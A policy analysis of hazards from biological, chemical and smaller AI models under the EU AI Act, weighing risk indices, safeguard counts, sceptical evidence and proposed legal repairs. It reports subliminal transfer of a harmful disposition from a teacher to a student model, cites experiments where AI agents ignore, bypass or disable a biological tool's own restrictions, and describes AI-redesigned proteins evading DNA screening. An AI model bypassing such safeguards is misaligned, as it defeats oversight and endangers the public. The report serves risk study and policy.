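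Bad tendencies can also pass from teacher to student through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a harmful disposition, had it write only lists of numbers, and then removed any numbers with an obvious bad meaning. A student trained on the lists gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary questions, against less than 1 per cent for students of a normal teacher. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A company that distils within its own model family is therefore at more risk than one that uses an unrelated teacher, and it can't rely on filtering the data. To show that a mini is "similarly safe", its provider would have to test the mini's refusals and tendencies directly, because low scores on capability benchmarks don't reveal them.

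## How hazardous are the models left outside the systemic-risk tier?

Most models outside the systemic-risk tier pose little danger, including weather models, music generators and most drug-discovery tools. The concern is about a small group of biological tools, some chemistry models, and small open language models. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to check these for hazardous capabilities.

### More attackers or worse attacks

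In its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two ways a model can add to the danger. It can lower the barriers, so that less skilled people can do what experts already can, or raise the ceiling, so that experts can do something worse than they already can.

General chatbots mostly raise the first concern, because they explain things and help when something goes wrong. Biological design tools mostly raise the second. Many are hard to use without training in both biology and programming, so they do little for a beginner, but they might help an expert find a design that nobody would have found by hand.

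The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the more immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the one with the worst long-term consequences. If that is right, the systemic-risk tier covers much of the immediate risk, because it consists mainly of large language models, but misses much of the long-term risk. However, the Belfer Center also lists open biological tools as lowering barriers, and a general model can operate a design tool for someone who couldn't use it alone.

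### A risk index of biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to work out which biological tools deserve attention (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogen properties, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They chose 57 of the most advanced and scored each on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores into a single rating.

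| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The figure of 23 per cent is easy to misread. It is a share of the most advanced tools, and the 13 Red tools are only about 1 per cent of all those found. Nobody scored the rest, but the share among them is probably much lower. (A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), gives the total as 1,107, which makes no difference here.)

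The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that 8 of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5 per cent) are fully open source. This is partly because availability counts towards the rating, so if two tools are equally capable, the one that anyone can download will score higher.

The review also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capability and its accessibility. Developers apparently didn't restrict the more dangerous tools any more than the less dangerous ones.

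According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the Red tools can predict, for example, which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine developers also need such predictions. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index also gave high priority to the protein model ESM3. So the European Commission would probably treat at least one of the tools that most worry specialists as entirely outside Chapter V.

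The index is a reasonable guide to which tools to test first, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out an attack with them. It also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory that will assess new tools as they appear.

### How many models have safeguards?

The research group Epoch AI has compiled a database of 1,196 AI models relevant to biology, released since September 2024. Only 3.2 per cent of them, or about 38 models, have any documented safeguards, such as output filters or limits on who can use the model. More than half of those 38 are frontier language models. Among the other models in the database, only 1.4 per cent, or about 17, have documented safeguards.

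Pre-release risk assessments are just as rare. About 30 models have one on record, and 60 per cent of those are again frontier language models. Evo 2, the genome model, is one of the few specialised models among them.

These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because most of the models, such as one that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, have no dangerous abilities that call for an access policy. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards. It used a language model to extract most of the data from published papers, and staff checked by hand every entry that listed a safeguard but left most of the others unchecked. Still, an earlier count that Bengio and colleagues cite found almost the same share, 3 per cent of 375 tools.

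In another respect, the figures understate the hazard, because a documented safeguard may not work. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 excluded certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data. As Epoch AI points out, anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the excluded kind of data and may recover the ability that the exclusion was meant to prevent.

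Someone may not even need to retrain the model to get hazardous output from it. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a review from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), cites work in which researchers got Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling dangerous human pathogens. It concludes that withholding training data is necessary but insufficient. The result is weaker evidence of the danger itself, because a sequence that resembles a known pathogen on a computer may not work, and the genomes of many known pathogens are already public.

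Companies that test their general models don't necessarily test their narrow ones. OpenAI has a framework for assessing biological and other severe risks, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues know of no case where the company used it to evaluate GPT-4b micro, its protein-engineering model.

Keeping a tool private prevents some misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the tool can do. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists examples of open and private tools. The protein tools Boltz-2 and RFdiffusion3 are open, while the companies Nabla and Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models.

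### Two experiments from 2025

The strongest evidence that these tools can produce working designs comes from bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that researchers designed with Evo models. Of the 285 designs tested, 16 could infect and kill *E. coli*.

That is a success rate of 5.6 per cent, which is remarkable for complete genomes, but the designers still depended on laboratory tests to find out which designs worked. Such tests are cheap and safe for bacteriophages. Testing a virus that infects people would require containment facilities, and tests on cells in a dish can't show how a virus would spread through a population. Bacteriophages also have small genomes that biologists understand very well. The experiment therefore shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it could design one capable of causing a human pandemic.

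The other experiment tested a safeguard outside the models. Companies that make DNA to order can use screening software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI protein-design tools to rewrite proteins of concern, and screening software missed some of the new versions even though their predicted shapes had hardly changed.

This weakness matters because DNA screening is one of the few checks that apply whichever model someone used. But a protein with the right predicted shape may not work. Lee and colleagues cite later research, including tests with harmless stand-in proteins, which suggests that current tools struggle to produce proteins that evade screening and still work. Developers have also updated their screening software. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent tests show that upgraded software can detect some AI-reworked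 sequences, though it will need continual updating.

### The sceptical case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and found it too weak to support popular fears. They knew of no case in which anyone had used a biological AI tool to cause real harm. Many of the studies were speculative, or gave too little detail about their methods for others to judge them.

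Their argument about biological tools has three main parts. First, the tools are less reliable than their reputation suggests. Even AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are less useful for some drug-discovery work than measured ones. Second, good data are scarce, expensive and often proprietary, so progress is likely to be uneven. Third, someone has to make a design before it can do harm, and that takes equipment, materials and practical skill learned mostly by doing. Scientists from the Soviet weapons programme described producing new bacterial strains as very difficult, even with state support.

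More recent sources support parts of this. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* still lists data quality, biological complexity and poor performance outside the training data as major constraints. The US National Academies found in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological models have a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. In a controlled trial in mid-2025, novices with access to language models were no more likely to complete a set of virology-related laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet.

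Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on practical know-how as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, which shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult skills alone. But the example comes from chemistry and the paper is about general models, so neither is much evidence of what a protein or genome model would add.

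The sceptical case is strongest against the claim that design tools will turn beginners into bioweapon makers, and weaker on the worst harm these tools could enable. In a table that Peppin and colleagues adapted from the National Academies, the barrier to creating an entirely new pathogen is high, but the barrier to modifying an existing virus is only medium. People who can do that work already have laboratory skills, so a better design could matter to them. The review also predates the bacteriophage experiment.

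Peppin and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk. They recommend paying more attention to models built or trained for biology, and less to general-purpose models as a whole. The AI Act does roughly the opposite, since its duty to assess hazards applies only to general-purpose models. People who doubt the risk and people who worry about it could therefore agree that the Act applies this duty to the wrong models, even though they disagree about how urgent the problem is.

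### Could ESM3 make four of seven steps easier?

Qureshi and colleagues make the most specific claim about a single model, ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that the model could make four of them easier: design, build, learn and weaponisation.

They argue that easing several steps matters even if none of them becomes easy, because an attacker has to succeed at all seven. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the separate chances:

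P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of seven steps, the overall chance is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. A tool that raises the chance to 60 per cent at four of those steps roughly doubles the overall chance, to 0.6⁴ × 0.5³, or about 1.6 per cent.

The same formula supports the sceptics, because how much the tool's help matters depends on the steps it doesn't affect. If one of the other three steps has a 1 per cent chance of success, the tool still doubles the overall chance, but only from about 1 in 6,400 to 1 in 3,100.

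The result also depends heavily on the tool helping with four steps. If it helped with only two, the overall chance would rise by 44 per cent instead of doubling. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They rated each step "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely" from ESM3's documentation, without measuring anything.

The ratings for designing an agent and learning from experiments are easier to accept than those for building and weaponising one. ESM3 is made to design proteins, and learning from one round of experiments to improve the next is close to how its developers used it. Building and weaponising an agent are largely physical work, so a protein model could help only indirectly.

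Qureshi and colleagues rate the open version of ESM3 because anyone can run it, and they assume that its core functions are the same as those of the larger versions. But the open version performed much worse than the large version on the hardest design tests, and its developers had filtered its training data. ESM3 would plausibly help a skilled attacker somewhat with design, but the claim about four steps is still an untested hypothesis.

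### No agreed way to measure the hazard

Testing it would be difficult. Ruiz Serra and colleagues reviewed 480 biological models, using an earlier Epoch AI dataset, and concluded that EU policy, including the AI Act, assumes "assessment methods for biological AI models that do not yet exist".

Safety methods for chatbots don't carry over to models that generate proteins. An evaluator can read a chatbot's answer, and a filter can search it for dangerous words, but a string of amino acids has no such words. Even a trained specialist may be unable to tell whether the string is dangerous without special software, which may be the same model that produced it.

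According to Epoch AI, 2.3 per cent of the models in its database, including Evo 2, have had some evaluation of risky abilities. But there is no shared method that would let a regulator compare two models or decide that one is safe enough to release.

We can't judge how hazardous biological models are from their training compute. For models whose developers give enough information, Epoch AI's estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest is well below the systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI also thinks that data limit these models more than compute does, so a small model with the right data could be more hazardous than a large one without it.

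Ruiz Serra and colleagues also found that no model in their survey had passed a full assessment of its readiness for clinical, regulatory or industrial use. This is mildly reassuring, because a tool that a drug company can't yet rely on will often fail an attacker too. But an attacker might need only one design that works, whereas a drug has to be safe and effective in almost every patient.

It would also be hard to get thousands of developers to use a shared method. Academic organisations were involved in 85 per cent of the models for which Ruiz Serra and colleagues had data on the type of organisation, and companies in only 38 per cent. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that self-regulation is less likely to succeed for biological tools because many research groups in many countries build them, whereas a few companies build the leading language models.

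### Chemistry

In a 2022 experiment that Ruiz Serra and colleagues cite, researchers showed that a model for designing drug molecules could propose highly toxic ones instead. They only designed the molecules on a computer and did not make them, but the experiment shows that a molecule generator isn't safe just because its purpose is harmless. Models as small as GenMol are also far below any plausible compute threshold.

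A new poison would probably add less to the worst possible harm than a new pathogen would. A chemical agent doesn't multiply or pass from person to person, and many deadly ones are already known. Making and handling the substance is harder for an attacker than finding one, and a model that only proposes molecules doesn't help with those steps.

Language models are more relevant to that part. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed in 2026 that training an open model on a frontier model's harmless answers can make the open model better at such tasks. Someone who did this would normally use too little compute to become a provider under the Commission's one-third rule. In chemistry, small open language models with extra training therefore look like a bigger gap in the Act than molecule generators do.

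### Cyberattacks

Sceptics of biological risk rely most on the fact that an attacker needs a laboratory. Cyberattacks don't require one, so a model's abilities can turn into harm much faster.

The evidence of misuse of frontier models is worrying. In a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic described malicious users ranging from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups. The company also said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). But Anthropic's leading models are large general-purpose ones. The company can monitor how people use them, and it blocked the activity it described.

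Nearly all models with serious cyber skills are likely to count as general-purpose models, because they write code and follow instructions. The main concern is general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier, especially those with public weights. Their providers don't have to test them for cyber offence, and nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer.

How much such models could do depends on their size. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model kept most of the programming ability of the model it was distilled from, while the smallest distilled model lost most of it. This suggests that a mid-sized open model could handle much of the routine coding in a cyberattack, although breaking into a network also takes many steps and a lot of adapting to surprises. A pure completion model such as Mellum-4b-base would add little, since it can't plan or act.

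### When a general model operates the narrow tool

The Act indirectly covers part of the hazard from narrow tools. A provider in the systemic-risk tier has to assess what its model could help people do, and under the Code of Practice it should test the model with the tools the model is expected to use. If customers are expected to connect the model to protein-design software, the provider should test the two together, even though the Act places no duty on the software's maker.

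This matters because general models can already operate such tools to some extent. Lee and colleagues gave seven frontier models web access and asked them to choose a suitable biological tool for a task. Many of the models chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the question only described a function, but they did worse when it described a realistic project.

The researchers then had the models do simple operations with two tools, ESM3 and EVEscape (which predicts how a virus might escape immunity). The models often succeeded, but few did so consistently, and many failures came from mishandling data. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. The researchers didn't check whether any of the resulting proteins would work, so the study measures whether a model can run the software, not whether it can design anything dangerous.

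Better instructions may remove some of these weaknesses. Kim and Romero (2026) found that AI agents doing protein design generally chose suitable tools but fell short of expert practice because they examined too few options and stopped too early. Forcing the agents to evaluate their designs more thoroughly improved the results substantially. Testing a model in its most basic form would therefore underestimate what a patient user could get from it.

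In Lee and colleagues' tests, the closed-weight frontier models often refused to help, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a real case in which its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The case shows that a company running its own model can see a worrying project at an early stage, although the request was for help with writing rather than the use of a design tool.

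Safeguards in the general model matter even more because those in the narrow tool may fail. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable a biological tool's own restrictions. It wants developers to test general models and biological tools together, and to monitor an agent's actions across a whole series of steps, since a single request may look harmless even when the series does not.

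How much of this protection applies depends on who, or what, operates the tool:

| Operator of the narrow tool | Does the Act require anyone to assess the hazard? | Can a provider see and stop misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model, used through its provider's service | Yes, the model's provider | Often |
| Systemic-risk model with public weights | Yes, the model's provider | Not once someone runs their own copy |
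| General-purpose model below the tier | No | Only if the provider runs it as a service |
| Skilled person, without a general model | No | Only if the tool runs as an online service |

The indirect approach is also limited in practice, because more than a thousand biological tools exist and a provider can test its model with only a few of them. It will presumably choose popular ones, so it may miss an obscure tool that matters for misuse.

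### When a skilled person runs the tool directly

An experienced biologist with some programming skill can download an open tool and use it without a chatbot, so there is no request for a general model to refuse or for a company to see. If the tool isn't a general-purpose model, Chapter V didn't require anyone to examine it before its release.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to turn a dangerous design into a working agent. Hardly any of them would want to, and those who did could already do harm without AI, so the relevant risk is the extra harm that a better design would allow. For the most serious cases, such as a virus that spreads more easily between people, current models still seem to be unreliable design tools.

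But these people also benefit most from a design tool, and the indirect safeguards miss them. This part of the hazard is probably unlikely to lead to harm today, but the harm could be very severe. The hazard could also grow without any model crossing the Act's compute thresholds, because a new dataset might improve a small model more than a hundredfold increase in compute would. If the improved model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it.

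## Can EU law reach a hazardous model that is not general-purpose?

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk under the AI Act even if its training took far less than 10^25 FLOP. This power could cover a small but dangerous general-purpose model, but not a protein or genome model that falls outside the Act's definition of general-purpose. Other EU laws deal with products, exports and laboratory materials, and hardly touch the models themselves.

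### How designation works

Article 51(1)(b), which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act Service Desk, covers a general-purpose model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities that normally define the tier. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the current text, gives most of the procedure:

1. **Someone raises the model.** The Commission can act on its own initiative, or the AI Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel has 60 independent experts, and under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) an alert needs the support of a majority of them, or 31 if every seat is filled.
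2. **The panel gives its reasons.** The European Commission's *Article 90* requires an alert to describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the tier.
3. **The AI Office investigates.** After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, it can use its powers to demand information or access to the model.
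4. **The Commission decides.** It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
5. **The provider takes on the stricter duties.** The model goes on a public list. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk tier, whereas the Commission has to justify adding a model to that tier by designation.

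ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the new panel's appointment in June. The European Commission lists misuse risks among the panel's areas of expertise, but not biology. One member, Cassidy Nelson, co-wrote an early analysis of biological tools under the Act. The panel held a special meeting in October 2026, but it was about loss of control and related subjects.

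Both grounds for an alert apply only to general-purpose models. The panel could still argue in an alert that a borderline model is general-purpose, since advising on classification is one of its tasks.

### What the Commission would weigh

The Commission must take seven criteria into account, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists in full. The Act doesn't say how much each one counts. Here is how they might apply to the largest version of the genome model Evo 2, if the Commission first accepted it as general-purpose:

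| Annex XIII criterion | Evo 2 40B | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 40.3 billion | Weakly |
| (b) Quality or size of the data | 9.3 trillion tokens | Somewhat |
| (c) Training compute | 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP | No, under a quarter of the 10^25 threshold |
| (d) Modalities and specific inputs and outputs, "e.g. biological sequences" | DNA in, DNA out | Yes |
| (e) Benchmarks, tasks without extra training, adaptability, autonomy, tools | Many tasks without retraining, learns from examples, but has no autonomy | Partly |
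| (f) Reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Free to download, so users need not register | Hard to show |
| (g) Registered end-users | Same | Hard to show |

The criteria measure a model's size, ability and popularity, but none directly measures how dangerous it is. The last two criteria even work against controlling misuse, because an open model that anyone can copy may have no registered users.

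Criterion (d) is more promising. It refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", which suggests that Evo 2 should be compared with other DNA models rather than with the best chatbots. But the Commission would need such a threshold for DNA, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that frameworks for assessing the misuse potential of biological models are still being developed.

The word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) may also help. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact". A model that could help cause an epidemic might fit that description even if it lacked general abilities such as essay writing. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", which leaves little room for a model that is dangerous but otherwise unremarkable.

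The Commission can "specify and update" the criteria in Annex XIII without new legislation, through a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to approve. It could add a criterion about hazards this way, but it could not drop the requirement that the model be general-purpose, because that requirement is in Article 51 itself.

### Why does Annex XIII mention biological sequences?

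The annex requires the Commission to consider biological sequences, but under the Guidelines a model that handles only biological sequences is probably not general-purpose. If it is not, the Commission would never apply the annex to it. There are two plausible explanations for this mismatch.

The drafters may have assumed that biological models could qualify as general-purpose, seeing DNA and proteins as modalities like any other, each with its own state of the art. Qureshi and colleagues find support for this in recital 110, which lists chemical and biological risks and so suggests to them that lawmakers were thinking beyond human language. But the recital is weak evidence for this, because it refers to lower barriers to weapons development, which is mostly a worry about chatbots.

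Alternatively, the drafters may have meant general models that also handle sequences. Such models already existed, including Galactica, a 2022 language model trained mainly on text but also on protein and gene databases. GovAI expected in 2024 that future combinations of language and biological models would be general-purpose and that the Act would cover them. These models give the mention of sequences a use, which weakens the argument that it would be pointless if purely biological models were excluded.

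The second explanation fits the text better, because the purpose stated at the start of the annex is to assess "a general-purpose AI model". The first may be closer to the history. A US executive order set a special rule for models trained on "biological sequence data" about six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the drafters may have had it in mind. That is a guess, though, and a court would give more weight to the wording. Under either explanation, the annex doesn't change the definition in Article 3(63).

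### The high-risk rules and the research exclusion

The Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management and human oversight, but these rules are a poor fit for biological design tools. Annex III lists the high-risk areas by intended use, such as recruitment and credit scoring. GovAI points out that weapons development is not on the list and that developers don't intend their tools for it anyway. The Commission can add new uses within the listed areas, but only Parliament and the Council can add a new area.

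A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The AI Act then applies together with the law on that product, as described in the Council of the EU's text of the 2026 amendments. A protein model inside a diagnostic device could fall under these rules, which start to apply to such products in August 2028. But the checks would be about patient safety, and a research tool that a biologist downloads is usually not a regulated product.

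The exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) can take a model out of the Act altogether. It depends on the purpose for which someone developed the model and put it into service, and a stranger's misuse doesn't change that purpose. This weakens GovAI's reason for doubting that the exclusion covers open biological tools, which is that nobody can know whether all their users are doing research.

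Hopkins relies on the Act's exclusion for scientific research to answer the concern that regulation would hurt academic work. But that exclusion could also exempt the models she wants the Act to cover. If Evo 2 counts as purely scientific, the Act would not cover it, however "general-purpose" is interpreted.

### Export control

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires a licence to export listed "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues report that the list includes some biotechnology items but no biological model weights or software.

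Exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell them that it may be intended for biological or chemical weapons. This rule could stop a company from sending a private model to a suspicious customer, but it does little to prevent anonymous downloads.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding biological foundation models to the list. Listing a private model, such as the large version of ESM3, would make it harder to send its weights abroad. Listing open models would probably achieve nothing, because the regulation generally exempts software that is already available without restrictions on passing it on. It could even encourage developers to publish their weights, since publication would free them from the licensing rules. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that export control also does little to stop someone already in the EU from misusing a model.

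### The proposed Biotech Act

The Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of it is about competitiveness, but it also covers biosecurity. According to the legislative tracker BILL, it would require screening and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern". The proposal gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example. Companies make and ship this DNA, so the rules would apply when someone tries to turn a design into a physical sample. They would not require the developer of the design tool to assess the tool.

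None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* says that Parliament and the Council must both approve the regulation. In mid-2026 it was still in Parliament's committees, where EU Reporter described a dispute over an extra year of patent-like protection for some new products. There is no sign that the two institutions have adopted it since.

A separate directive accompanies the Biotech Act regulation, and news about the directive can make the regulation seem further along than it is. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported the Council's agreement on the directive in June. The Cyprus News Agency says the directive covers genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. *GM microbes* (2026), by the campaign group Save Our Seeds, reports that Parliament voted in November to loosen the rules on releasing modified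 microorganisms. That vote appears to concern the same directive, and it did not bring any screening of DNA orders into force.

### What the proposed repairs would catch

Several groups have proposed ways to close the gap, and four models make useful test cases for these proposals. Three are biological: the large version of ESM3, its small open version, and Evo 2 40B. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter language model distilled from a larger one, with cumulative compute of about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It is already general-purpose but falls below the systemic-risk threshold.

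| Repair | ESM3 large | ESM3 open | Evo 2 40B | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read "generality" broadly, then designate | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly, if the research exclusion doesn't apply | Possible today, but hard to justify |
| Revise the Guidelines | Ordinary duties only | Only if the new test ignores compute | Ordinary duties only | No change |
| Amend the Act so that hazard is enough | If hazardous | If hazardous | If hazardous and not excluded as research | If hazardous |
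| Add a 10^23 FLOP line for biological models | Yes | No | Yes, if not excluded as research | No |
| Screen DNA orders | Catches some designs | Catches some designs | Catches some designs | Only if the misuse involves ordering DNA |

### Reading "generality" broadly and designating

Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is for the Commission to decide that breadth within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose, and then designate the model under Article 51(1)(b). They would prefer the Commission to revise the Guidelines soon afterwards, so that other developers know whether their own models count as general-purpose.

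Evo 2 40B and the large version of ESM3 are the best candidates. The open version of ESM3 is a much weaker candidate because it performs some of its tasks poorly and does badly on most of the Annex XIII criteria. This is awkward because Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version.

The distilled model's generality is not in dispute. The Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, but models of that size rarely reach that level. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so a modest language model that operates laboratory software well would be easier to designate than one that only answers questions. However, if someone else then retrained the model with too little compute to meet the one-third rule, the new version might have no provider, and the Commission would have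 nobody to whom it could address a designation.

For an academic developer, designation would be a heavy burden. The Arc Institute would take on all the duties of the systemic-risk tier for Evo 2 and lose the relief for open-source models. Some of these duties make little sense for a model that people have already downloaded, because the institute can't secure public weights or see what users do with their copies. Restricting access, which Qureshi and colleagues call a typical mitigation, would not affect those copies.

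If breadth within biology makes Evo 2 general-purpose, it also makes every comparable model general-purpose, unless the model is excluded as research. The providers of those models would then owe the ordinary duties automatically, whether or not the Commission examined the models.

The main objection, from Hopkins, is that deciding model by model would leave gaps. A successful court challenge by one provider could also close this route for other biological models. The reassessment procedure only covers whether a model still presents systemic risks, so a provider that denies that Chapter V applies to it at all would have to go to the EU courts.

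### Revising the Guidelines

The Commission wrote the Guidelines and can change them on its own. Hopkins wants it to change them for biological models as a class, either by adopting her broad reading of "language" or by defining generality in biology. Qureshi and colleagues suggest three possible changes: dropping the language requirement, making an exception to it, or adding a test for models that do many distinct tasks within one specialised domain.

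These versions would cover very different sets of models. Without the language requirement, any model above 10^23 FLOP would meet the criterion, including the large version of ESM3 and Evo 2 40B. So would the chess and weather models that the Commission gives as examples of out-of-scope models, and the exception clause would then have to exclude them. Accepting biological sequences as language would be more precise, but it would include a large model that performed only one protein task, until its provider invoked the exception.

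A test of breadth within a domain comes closest to the real question. If it kept the compute threshold, it would cover only a handful of biological models. Dropping the threshold might bring in the open version of ESM3, but it might also bring in many small academic models, including harmless ones in chemistry and materials science.

Whichever version the Commission chose, the new guidance would only put biological models in the lower tier, without requiring anyone to test for hazards. Hopkins writes that only the most powerful models would face the strictest requirements, but no biological model in this comparison comes near 10^25 FLOP, so none would face them unless the Commission also designated it.

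The burden would therefore be modest for developers of open-source models such as Evo 2, and somewhat heavier for a university that released a model under a non-commercial licence. In return, the AI Office could ask for the university's technical documentation and would learn more about which models exist.

The main objection is that guidelines can't extend the law. If "significant generality" means breadth across fields, the Commission can't change that by rewriting a non-binding document, and a developer could ignore the new version and defend its view in court.

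### Letting hazard alone suffice

Qureshi and colleagues also propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. They call this robust but slow. It is the only fix that could cover all four test cases, because designation would no longer depend on whether a model is general-purpose.

Changing Article 51 would not be enough, though. Lawmakers would also have to change Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk specific to general-purpose models, Article 55, which puts its duties on the providers of those models, and Article 90, which limits the panel's alerts to them. They would also need a criterion for hazard, since a small dangerous model such as the open version of ESM3 could score low on every criterion in the current annex except the one about biological sequences.

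Amending the Act need not take many years. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force by July 2026. But lawmakers were under pressure to agree because a deadline for the high-risk rules was approaching, and an amendment to cover hazardous models that are not general-purpose has no such deadline. Lawmakers also left Article 51 unchanged when they amended the Act through the omnibus.

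The duty could also go in a different law. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, five organisations, including RAND Europe and the think tank Pour Demain, call for mandatory risk assessments by developers of biological tools with a high risk of misuse. They regard such assessments as outside the scope of the AI Act. The Biotech Act would be an obvious place to require them.

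How much this would burden academics depends on who must do the assessment. If every developer had to, hundreds of research groups would need expertise that few of them have. If the duty applied only to tools a regulator had already identified as worrying, very few groups would be affected. Only 13 tools received the highest rating in RAND's risk index.

GovAI raises a more serious problem, which is that testing a design tool could mean creating a dangerous design that nobody had before, whereas testing a chatbot for biological risks usually means checking whether it reveals things experts already know. Confirming that the new design works could mean physically making it, so a badly written duty to test could increase the danger. GovAI recommends that governments start by reviewing the published literature for evidence of dangerous abilities, which costs less and creates no new hazards. This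 would also move most of the work from universities to the state.

GovAI adds that governments should keep such reviews confidential, because they could draw attention to dangerous information. The AI Act, however, requires a public list of designated models. This hardly matters for a large chatbot, but officially listing an obscure, freely downloadable tool as dangerous could attract users to it. A hazard-based amendment would therefore need an exception to the publication rule.

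### The American line at 10^23

Lawmakers could avoid measuring hazard by setting a separate compute threshold for biology. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did this. The rule, quoted in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

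The order required companies to report their development plans, their security measures and the results of any adversarial testing. It did not require anyone to test a model or hold back its release. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

It caught very few models:

- **xTrimoPGLM-100B**, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10^23 operations. It was the only model clearly over the line when Epoch AI did its analysis. But its developers were Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, so it is doubtful that the US government could have made them report.
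- **ESM3's large version** exceeded the line about tenfold when it appeared in 2024, and its developer was an American company. The medium and open versions were below it.
- **Galactica** exceeded 10^23 operations, and GovAI counted it among three models over the threshold. It probably escaped the rule, because biological data made up only a minority of its training data.
- **Evo 2 40B** would have been more than 22 times over the line, but it came out a month after the order ended. The duty was also on companies, so it is unclear whether a non-profit institute would have had to report.

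Epoch AI identified a loophole in the word "primarily". A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens of training data. All the known protein sequences, roughly 7 billion, would come to about 2.1 trillion tokens at 300 amino acids each. A developer could include every one of them, and nearly 80 per cent of the training data would still be something else. Such a model would have been below the general threshold of 10^26 operations, and exempt from the biological threshold because its training data was not primarily biological.

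EU law has the reverse problem, because it covers the mixed model, which generates language, but misses the purely biological one. A European version of the American threshold would therefore add to the existing rules without duplicating them.

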